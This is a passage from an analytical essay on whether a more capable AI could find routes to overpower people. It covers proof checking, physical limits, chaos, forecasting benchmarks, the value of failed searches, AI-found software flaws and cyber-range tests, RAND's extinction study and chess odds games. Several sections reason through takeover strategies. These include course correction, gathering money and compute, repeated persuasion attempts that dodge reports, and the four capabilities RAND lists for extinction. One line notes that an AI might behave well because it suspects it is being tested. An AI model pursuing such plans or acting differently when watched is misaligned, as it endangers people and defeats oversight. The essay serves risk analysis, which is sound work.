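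The whole proof is harder to classify. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it within a day, before anyone could say how it worked. Alpöge admitted that he did not yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out. In the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the number theorist Frank Calegari concluded that having a proof is now quite different from understanding it.

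A proof that people can check does not show that AI has become strongly uncontainable in mathematics. Once a complete proof is written down, it has already succeeded, and nothing remains to be tried out in the world. Anyone who had received the 17 million lines a year earlier could have run the checker and learned that they were correct. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would have been to show experts a short outline of the approach beforehand and ask whether it would work. If they had confidently said no, that would have been evidence of something closer to strong uncontainability.

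Even in mathematics, checking is not entirely automatic. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this is the statement people care about. Results that come as ordinary papers need more human work. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that some of the October papers later needed correcting or withdrawing. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent of Lean. A company that asks its AI for a plan to enter a new market can't run a program to certify that the plan will work and do no harm.

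### When the answer key was wrong

In physics, people have checked an AI against answers they already had. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. Each problem required known techniques, had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, and would typically take a world expert about a day or less to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access but no human hints, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of less than $3.

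Astra's score looked lower at first because several of its answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. The researchers went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own work. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

The specialists could recognise the right answer when they looked again, so this is not strong uncontainability. It barely counts as ordinary uncontainability, because the problems called for no new strategy. But it shows that even without exotic plans, a reviewer who disagrees with a more accurate solver may be wrong at first. Here the disagreement was visible, the answer was a number and the experts had time to look for their mistakes. A reviewer judging whether an AI's proposal is safe may have none of these advantages.

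The study also shows that a very capable solver can misjudge its options. Without internet access, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. The problem it failed in both settings asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The person who set the problem knew which equation had produced the curve, but the AI had to work backwards. A weaker reasoner can keep an advantage over a stronger one by having information the stronger one lacks.

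Chandra and colleagues add that autonomous AI agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite their success in mathematics. A physicist has to choose an interesting question and turn it into a calculation before there is anything to solve. In the researchers' experience, AI agents were poor at judging which questions matter and at switching to an easier related question when they got stuck. The researchers stress that these are impressions and not predictions. Still, the impressions are a reason not to assume that an agent that is good at well-defined problems is good at everything a planner has to do.

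### What physical law and experiment rule out

Great intelligence can fail to help when a task is so easy that people already do it perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. If many of the tasks involved in gaining power are that hard, a capable planner has fewer good options than the size of the domain suggests.

Physical law sets the firmest limits. No agent, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with chemical reagents, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, expects that a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and probably could not solve the halting problem. People listing possible dangers can use these limits to rule out whole classes of plans without predicting what the AI would do.

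Overpowering people does not require breaking any law of physics, as conquerors have shown many times. Nielsen also doubts that known physics excludes cheap ways of causing a worldwide disaster. He discusses ice-nine, the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's fictional form of water, which is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. One objection is that if such a substance were possible, the random motion of molecules in the oceans would have made it by now. Nielsen replies that an arrangement of molecules could be far too unlikely to arise by chance and still be possible to design. Something a little like ice-nine's spread happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria began to release oxygen, which probably poisoned many other forms of life. None of this shows that a cheap recipe for disaster exists, but it does show that no known rule excludes one.

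Nielsen gives more weight to three barriers that slow discovery. The first is that some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence. The second is a lack of resources. The physicists who found the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still needed an enormous particle accelerator. The third is the need for experiments. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power could not deduce how the human body works without observing it, because that depends on accidents of evolutionary history.

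Thinking can achieve a lot where an accurate theory exists and the relevant facts are known. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Its inventors discovered it by reasoning about existing ideas.

On this view, the proofs of 2026 are evidence about only one of the barriers. Mathematicians need no particle accelerators and few experiments, so a system that is good at thinking should do best in mathematics. The results show that AI can get past intellectual barriers that had stopped people for generations, but they provide little evidence about how quickly the same systems could develop a drug or a weapon.

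The need for experiments is also less of a barrier than it first appears, because people have already published the results of so many. When Chandra and colleagues cut off Astra's internet access, it still solved 46 of the 50 problems, and they infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. An AI could combine published findings that no single person has read together. Where existing results don't imply the answer, it would still have to run new experiments, which take time, equipment and usually the help of people who might ask questions.

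In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that Yudkowsky and Soares are inconsistent about the need for experiment. They compare training an AI to evolution, and say you could not predict evolution's specific results, such as the peacock's tail, "no matter how clever you are". But they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life. Lee asks how an AI could build living things to order so quickly if they are too complex for any intelligence to predict.

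The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because an AI could fail to predict that evolution would produce peacocks and still learn how a peacock's cells work by examining them. But Lee's objection does weaken the claim about speed. If organisms are full of historical accidents, an AI has to discover those accidents by observation, and many biological experiments take weeks or months however clever their designer is. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a reason to think that existing data contain most of what the AI would need.

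If experiments can reveal what is going on inside a complicated organism, they can also help people learn something about a complicated AI. But a capable AI, unlike bacteria, might behave well because it suspects that someone is testing it.

### Chaos and the value of long plans

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every d days. If it starts at size e and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size E, the forecast lasts for

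T = d × log₂(E / e) days.

Better measurement makes e smaller, but only its logarithm counts. If errors double every two days, measuring 1,000 times more accurately adds

2 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 20 days.

Measuring a million times more accurately extends the forecast by about 40 days. Extending it by a year would require measuring about 10⁵⁵ times more accurately, which is impossible in practice because heat and quantum effects put some uncertainty into every physical system.

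Weather is the standard example. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, forecasts become random after about 15 days. If errors double every two days, a forecaster with instruments 1,000 times better could reach about 35 days, but would still know nothing about next summer's weather beyond the usual averages. Those averages are sometimes enough, such as when a planner needs rain at some point in the next year but not on a particular date.

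The same may be true of people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically under some conditions, but nobody has established how unpredictable this makes a whole brain. If the effect is large, even a superintelligence could not work out exactly what a particular person would say next month, and precise long-term manipulation would be difficult. It could still influence what people are likely to do, as advertisers already do.

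In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman build a broader argument on this kind of unpredictability. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but they expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer. Simple rules may do well enough at very short range, and nobody can beat a crude guess at very long range, so extra intelligence helps most in between. They conclude that AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, because others can test an engineer's work straight away but may need years to judge a chief executive's strategy.

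Barak and Edelman cite the tests that Swedish men take on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and chief executives of large companies only about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. They infer that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs with long horizons. The evidence is suggestive but weak. Companies may choose leaders for their confidence or connections, and we can infer little from differences among people about an agent far outside the human range. One reader of the essay also pointed out that an AI would need to find only one long plan that worked, so even if returns generally diminish, there could be an exception.

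The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute Barak and Edelman's argument, because they expected AI to do well at work like proofs, which others can judge on their own merits as soon as they are written. A better test would be whether AI can foresee events in the world, where chaos and other people make prediction harder.

### Forecasting as a test of the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people in many areas already perform close to the "irreducible error", the error that comes from randomness in the events themselves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

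The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this forecasting test. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

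People dispute how much this proves. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound and directly relevant to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

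Another worry is that an AI can score well on ForecastBench by repeating the current market price, which the benchmark gives entrants for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 forecasters and found that none clearly beat the price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. That group includes the superforecaster median, so the finding does not favour people over AI. It could mean that market prices are already close to the limit of what anyone can know.

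The entrants that AI beat in the Metaculus Cup were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters remained ahead of individual AI systems on a separate Metaculus leaderboard.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not pull well ahead of trained teams at forecasting. That prediction has not failed, since AI has so far roughly matched individuals, but it looks less secure than it did in 2025. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, goes too far if it counts parity as a refutation. But if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the irreducible error, AI scores should soon level off near those of the best people. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI will far surpass them instead at about 70 percent.

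That essay also argues that small percentage improvements can hide large differences in forecasting skill. It discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports results and 6 percent for film takings, which could suggest that there is little room to predict better than the simple models. For sport, the market's improvement on the simple model was half as large as the improvement from knowing how good the two teams were. Sports leagues also try to keep matches close, so even a great forecaster could not improve on the simple models by much.

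Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a planner takes a certain action, matter more to the planner than ordinary forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to measure this skill better. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible in the real world. Tests of forecasts over several years have barely begun.

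The prediction about persuasion is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many experiments ask people only to change their opinion or give up a £20 bonus, which is very different from persuading them to do something dangerous. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and compare the task to talking a dog out of a bone. But a persuader does not always have to overcome someone's self-interest, since fraudsters succeed by misleading people about what is in their interest.

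### Correcting course

Critics of these limits reply that a planner does not need to predict far ahead. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the next shot is easy to control. A driver on the way to the airport doesn't know which roads will be blocked. Both succeed by watching what happens and responding.

A planner that can regularly correct its course can keep errors small even in a chaotic system. Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that the planner starts one unit away from its target. Without corrections, it is 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, units away after 30 days. If it can bring the error back to one unit every day, the error never grows beyond √2, or about 1.4 units, whether the plan lasts a month or ten years.

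Repeated small corrections work well against chaos as long as the planner can keep observing and acting. They fail for plans that require an early commitment, such as releasing something that nobody can recall. People can also respond to surprises, and a less intelligent opponent who reacts faster than the planner may undo each correction before it has much effect.

The reply to Barak and Edelman works only in part. A long campaign can consist of short steps, and the planner can judge each one by its immediate results. For example, it could gather money and computing power without knowing exactly how it would use them. But it would still have to judge which short-term gains were worth having, and pursuing some of them might provoke people into stopping it. Barak and Edelman also expect people to have their own AI systems that are good at short tasks, and those systems would help people correct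 course too.

Course correction could also make persuasion easier, because a planner can try again with someone else. If 1 person in 1,000 would agree to a harmful request, asking 5,000 people gives a better than 99 percent chance that at least one agrees. But if 1 in 100 of those people would report the request, the planner should expect about 50 reports. Trial and error therefore works much less well when the planner depends on secrecy.

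The reply is weakest against Nielsen's barriers of experiment and resources. Correcting course is a form of experiment, so a planner has to wait for the results of each attempt. If it needs to know how a new virus behaves in people, it can adjust its design after each trial, but it still needs time to run the trials and a laboratory to run them in. Physical law also remains a limit, since no number of attempts will make an impossible outcome possible. These limits are weakest in software, where an AI can make thousands of attempts in an hour on a private copy of a program, and where AI systems have already found flaws that people had missed.

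## What follows when people look for a route and find none

People who want to know whether a capable AI has a route open to it can look for one. If they find nothing, how strong that evidence is depends on how thoroughly they searched. Failing to find a lost earring after an hour's search is good evidence that it is somewhere else if the place searched was a small flat, but almost none if it was a beach.

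### What a failed search is worth

Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a route exists. Let s be the search power, which is the probability that the search would find a route if one existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a route exists is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose the probability that a route exists, p, is 0.5, and the probability that searchers find a route if there is one, s, is 0.9. In 100 such cases, 50 contain a route and the searchers find 45 of them. They find nothing in the other 55 cases, 5 of which contain a route, so the probability that a route exists when they find none is 5/55, or about 0.09. If s is only 0.1, the searchers find 5 of the 50 routes. They find nothing in 95 cases, 45 of which contain a route, so the probability is 45/95, or about 0.47.

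| Probability of a route before the search | After failure with s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

If a search has only a 10% chance of finding a route that exists, finding none lowers anyone's estimate that there is one by no more than three percentage points, so people who disagreed before the search will still disagree after it.

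A route that nobody will ever find is harmless, so s should be the chance that people would find a route if the AI could find one. This chance should be high if the searchers are as capable as the AI in that domain and have as much time and information, but it may be close to zero if they are much weaker. People who disagree about what a failed search shows therefore largely disagree about how much more capable the AI is than the searchers.

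Repeating a weak search helps only if the searchers have different blind spots. If ten independent searches with s = 0.1 all found nothing, they would lower the probability that a route exists from 50 percent to 26 percent. Ten teams with the same training and assumptions may do little better than one. If every route depends on a fact that nobody knows, as the air conditioner did for the 11th-century builder, adding more searchers doesn't help.

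Dellsén explains in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can mean two different things. If it means that not having seen something is no reason to doubt that it exists, it is wrong. Someone who has never seen a pink elephant has some reason to think there are none, because seeing none is more likely if none exist. The saying is more plausible if it means that not having seen something is often too little to justify confidence that it isn't there, since many things exist that any one person has never come across. Dellsén derives a formula equivalent to the one above, in which the answer depends only on the prior probability and the search power.

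### Theories that nobody had thought of

Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out every rival they can think of, so philosophers of science have long argued about failed searches for alternatives. John Stuart Mill warned that there are probably a thousand further hypotheses that, "for want of anything analogous in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Mill along with the physicist Pierre Duhem, who considered an experiment meant to decide whether light is a swarm of particles or a wave. Duhem argued that refuting one theory would not prove the other, because light might be something else. Physicists now describe light with quantum theory, which fits neither of the old theories.

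The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists have repeatedly accepted theories without thinking of serious rivals that the evidence of their day supported just as well. Astronomers in the 18th century, for example, had thought of no serious rival to Newton's theory of gravity, although their observations would have fitted Einstein's equally well. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing such rivals too, especially to theories about things that nobody can observe directly.

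The conclusion follows only if today's searches are like the earlier ones. Dellsén replies that they often are not, and that the chance that scientists have overlooked a rival theory depends on how long they have worked with the current one and how their community is organised. Stanford accepts that people usually rule out alternatives reliably in everyday life, as when a mechanic works out why a car won't start. He describes explaining what separates the reliable cases from the unreliable ones as "one of the hardest problems facing the contemporary philosophy of science" (quoted in Marshall 2021, *Stanford: Chasing Duhem*).

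Looking for the routes an AI could take in a rich domain seems closer to fundamental physics than to car repair, because the searchers have no experience of an agent like the one they are worried about. Missing a route also has different consequences from missing a physical theory, because an AI that wanted to overpower people would be looking for the routes they had missed.

### When failure supports a theory

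Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that failing to find a rival can support even an untested theory. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data within the kind of theory they used. They therefore strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to produce a Higgs particle, and experimenters there found one in 2012.

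The proof treats the number of possible rivals as unknown and makes five assumptions:

- If you already knew how many rivals exist, hearing that nobody had found one would tell you nothing more about whether the theory is right.
- The difficulty of the problem does not depend on the number of rivals.
- Having more rivals never makes a failed search more likely, and having a harder problem never makes it less likely.
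- Having more rivals never makes it more likely that the theory scientists hold is right.
- You are unsure how many rivals there are, and at least some of the numbers you consider possible differ in how likely they make both a failed search and the theory's being right.

The result holds as long as you aren't certain that there are infinitely many rivals. A follow-up, *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014), proves a more general version without the second assumption.

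None of this determines how strongly a failed search supports the conclusion that there is no route. As Dawid and colleagues point out, failure also supports the explanation that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, perhaps more strongly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an AI has a route, and an even chance that the people looking for it are strong or weak searchers. Strong searchers would find an existing route 90 percent of the time (s = 0.9), and weak ones 10 percent of the time (s = 0.1). After the search finds nothing, the probability that there is no route rises from 10 to 18 percent, while the probability that the searchers are weak rises from 50 to 83 percent.

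People can separate the two explanations by looking at what happened after earlier failures. According to *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), a theory's lack of known rivals counts for more if other theories without known rivals have tended to predict new results correctly. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the argument has real force only if people assign implausible initial probabilities to the number of rivals. Dawid (2021) replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities the argument needs are reasonable in a successful research field.

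Nobody has a record of how often people correctly judged that a highly capable AI could not overpower them. The closest comparison is computer security, where experts spend years looking for ways into a system and sometimes find out later that they missed one.

### Flaws that outlasted their reviewers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's technical report, many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. Developers have since fixed both.

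Many people had examined the code for years, which should have made overlooked flaws less likely, but they didn't catch these. Automated tests had reached the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times. If each test independently had a one-in-a-million chance of detecting the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was under 1 percent, so it is more likely that the tests shared a blind spot.

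Developers fix the flaws people find, so the flaws left for Mythos Preview were bound to be ones that people had missed. These discoveries therefore do not show that human reviewers are bad at finding flaws. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 serious flaws and reviewers have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will find about 990, but the chance that they find all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, and an attacker may need only one of those that remain.

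Some of the AI's advantage came from searching many times. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that the search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. Human experts might have found some of the same flaws if anyone had paid them to look as many times. A missed route is about as dangerous whether people cannot see it or can't afford to keep looking, but a bigger budget would solve only the second problem.

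In another case, a model found that an ordinary user of a shared computing system could reach other users' data by combining five steps. The search cost less than £150. Engineers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found the path "comprehensible but unintuitive", and AISI says routine review would probably have missed it. This is ordinary uncontainability, since the engineers could follow the path once they saw it.

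Comparing different searchers on the same systems gives a better estimate of s. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. If every challenge has a solution, search power (s) was about 0.38 for Astra and 0.15 for Sol here. Starting from even odds that a similar system has a way in, a failure by Sol would lower the probability to 46 percent and a failure by Astra would lower it to 38 percent, so neither failure would justify calling the system secure.

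### A network with no known way in

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published the results of a test that comes close to the case where people build something, know of no way to break it and give it to a more capable searcher. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The builders did not plant a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

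The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, with no guidance beyond that objective. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and one of the usual protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security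 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Haigh also thought the network might be more secure than many real ones.

The most important caveat is that the institute made a mistake when it set up the network, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. This makes the result less impressive as a measure of the models' skill. But it reflects worse on the builders, because these specialists had spent months on the network and did not know they had left a hole in it.

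Repeated runs of one model mostly measure what that model can do, so someone who had tested Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol could have drawn a badly wrong conclusion. If they had run it ten times without success, treated each run as an independent search with s = 0.3, and started from even odds, they would have put the chance that a way in existed at under 3 percent. But there was one, and a newer model found a way in on every run.

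Conclusions drawn from a failed search can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier test network with much weaker defences from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reports. Eight months later, every completed run against the institute's hardest network succeeded. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. The organisations' networks may not have changed, but a search that found nothing in 2025 is now much weaker evidence of what an attacker could find.

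### Why security may be a special case

Software is an unusually good place to look for hidden routes, because an AI can often read the whole program and test its ideas quickly and secretly on a private copy. Large programs also contain many mistakes, so p is high before anyone starts looking. An AI looking for a way to overpower people through politics or biology would have few of these advantages. An AI's success at finding flaws in software is therefore weak evidence that equally good routes exist elsewhere.

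Human reviewers had most of the same advantages, though. They could read the code of OpenBSD and FFmpeg and test it safely, yet they missed serious flaws for decades. In fields where people can't safely test a suspected route, they are probably worse at finding routes. So outside software, there may be fewer routes for an AI to find, but a human search that finds none is also weaker evidence that none exist.

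People can search for routes more effectively by using AI. Mythos Preview, for example, found flaws that developers then fixed, which closed real routes. This works best when the searching AI is as capable as the one people are worried about and reports everything it finds.

### RAND's search for an extinction threat

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried a broader search in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of three set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and left aside whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and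 deliberate changes to the climate.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND team's conclusions on three threats. The team found no plausible way for an AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. For pathogens, they could not determine whether extinction was likely and could not rule it out. They judged that deliberate climate change could in principle cause extinction and might refute their hypothesis, but it was unclear how an AI would bring about such a change. RAND's search therefore did not rule out extinction from two of the three threats.

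The nuclear finding is the firmest because it depends least on how well anyone can search for a route. Vermeer writes that even all the world's warheads would probably leave survivors, since people are so numerous and spread out. If that estimate is right, an AI could not kill everyone with the existing weapons, however cleverly it used them. But whether an AI could deceive the people who control those weapons depends heavily on how clever it is.

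Examining threats one at a time also misses combinations, and the RAND team acknowledged that a capable adversary might use several methods together. Three kinds of threat can combine in four ways, and ten kinds in 1,013. Most of those combinations would probably make no sense as plans, but someone would have to check them to know.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three fields. The team had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. One reader defended RAND, saying that an AI would have only a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction and that critics should begin by naming a strategy the team had missed. That is a reasonable request, but if the critics' own search power is low, their failure to name a strategy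 is also weak evidence that none exists.

The Observatory also objects that RAND set the bar too high, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. This shows that people can be overpowered without being wiped out, but not that an AI could do it, since the Dutch were facing an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities.

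Vermeer thinks it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone, but opposes halting its development because people care about the benefits. His team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. This list may be more useful than the verdicts on particular threats, because if every route requires all four, people could block routes they have never thought of by denying an AI any one of them. But the team drew the list from three scenarios about extinction, and not all of it applies to other ways of overpowering people. For example, an AI that wanted to rule people rather than kill them might not need to keep running without human maintenance, because it could leave people to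 run the power stations.

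## How large a disadvantage a capability gap can overcome

People may fail to find a way for an AI to defeat them because there isn't one. A newly built AI would run on people's computers and electricity, and people would also control the armies, factories and courts. A chess champion will lose to a beginner from a bad enough starting position, and critics of the argument think an AI would start in a position like that.

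*Intelligence risk and distance to endgame*, a short online post, gives the simplest case. Its writer would expect to lose a normal game to Deep Blue, but to beat it, or any stronger program, with a king and rook against a lone king. A lone king cannot give checkmate, and beginners learn a method for trapping it that works against every defence. The program's skill therefore makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses.

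In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines an AI 100 times smarter than people at everything they do. He says he could still beat it at chess if it had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game about gathering resources and building armies, he thinks great human players would probably win consistently with a 30-second head start. In his last game, "Conquer the World", a lone agent has to defeat every nation on Earth without dying. He compares this to starting StarCraft with a single unit when the opponent's bases already cover the map, and concludes that no strategy could win consistently.

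These examples show that intelligence cannot overcome every disadvantage, but not how large a disadvantage it can overcome. The best evidence on that comes from odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces.

### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), by the blogger titotal, tests how large a material advantage an ordinary player needs against a strong chess engine. titotal is rated about 1100 and Stockfish 14 about 3549, so the Elo formula predicts that titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million games from equal forces. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it played without its two bishops, titotal won about half, though the post describes only four games with that handicap. When it played without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, a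 win rate of about 2 percent.

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Chess players traditionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so a full set without the king comes to 39. Without its queen, Stockfish had 30 points to titotal's 39, a 30 percent advantage for titotal. If the players exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 to 18, a 50 percent advantage, and Stockfish would have far fewer pieces left to set traps with.

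By this count a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but having an extra rook helped titotal much less. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces. By the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material it had given up.

An advantage is also worth less to people who can't hold on to it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The child will probably soon lose a piece by accident. As a child, titotal used to lose to their father even when he played without his queen. Humanity's resources would count for less against an AI if governments were slow to use them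 or used them badly.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details hardly mattered, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". By the same reasoning, titotal replied, Stockfish should obviously win without its queen, and it doesn't.

### Engines built to play from behind

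Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent for this test. Its developers had tuned it for games that start with all the pieces, so it was poorly prepared to start without a queen. It also chooses moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. Against the best replies, every move loses when Stockfish is a queen down, so it gives little preference to the move most likely to confuse an amateur.

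*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference using rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks at random will break even in the long run against any opponent, good or bad. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Playing paper every time would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, but an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win every round.

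The volunteers behind Leela, the neural-network chess engine, have built versions that take this kind of risk. They avoid equal trades of pieces, sometimes accepting a worse position to do so, and choose pawn structures that are unfamiliar to people. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The engine often has to give up another pawn or two to have any chance of winning.

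Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much it helps a chess engine to allow for its opponent's mistakes. Playing without its queen against a fixed opponent, the engine Leela won 35 percent of games when its ordinary search examined 800 positions a move, but only 25 percent when it examined 20,000. The deeper search found answers to Leela's traps that the opponent would have missed, so Leela stopped setting them. Joshi changed the search so that it soon stops refining its estimate of how the opponent will reply but continues to improve Leela's own moves. With a similar amount of computation, the new version won 58 percent of games at 800 positions and 82 percent at 20,000, the latter more than triple the ordinary search's rate.

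In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, whom The Spectator describes as the world number two, played a blitz match with an extra knight against the chess engine Leela. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds a move, and Nakamura lost 14 to 2. Other players in the world's top 50 had done even worse, scoring 4 percent in 80 games, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* Kaufman, who helps run the Leela odds project, thought an extra rook for the human would make a match competitive at that speed.

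Nakamura then played Leela with an extra rook and lost by 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura had expected the extra rook to help him more. By the Elo formula, his scores in the knight and rook matches correspond to gaps of about 340 and 130 points, so the extra rook was worth only about 210 points more than the extra knight. The matches were short, though, and Leela had faster hardware for the second.

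### What thinking time is worth

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports on a November 2025 event where 19 strong players played Leela at a club at a much slower pace. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and took steps to rule out cheating. Leela still moved at blitz speed, on a home computer that played up to 12 games at once. Most games were at rook odds, and the report compares these with Leela's blitz games at the same handicap against grandmasters in the world's top 50.

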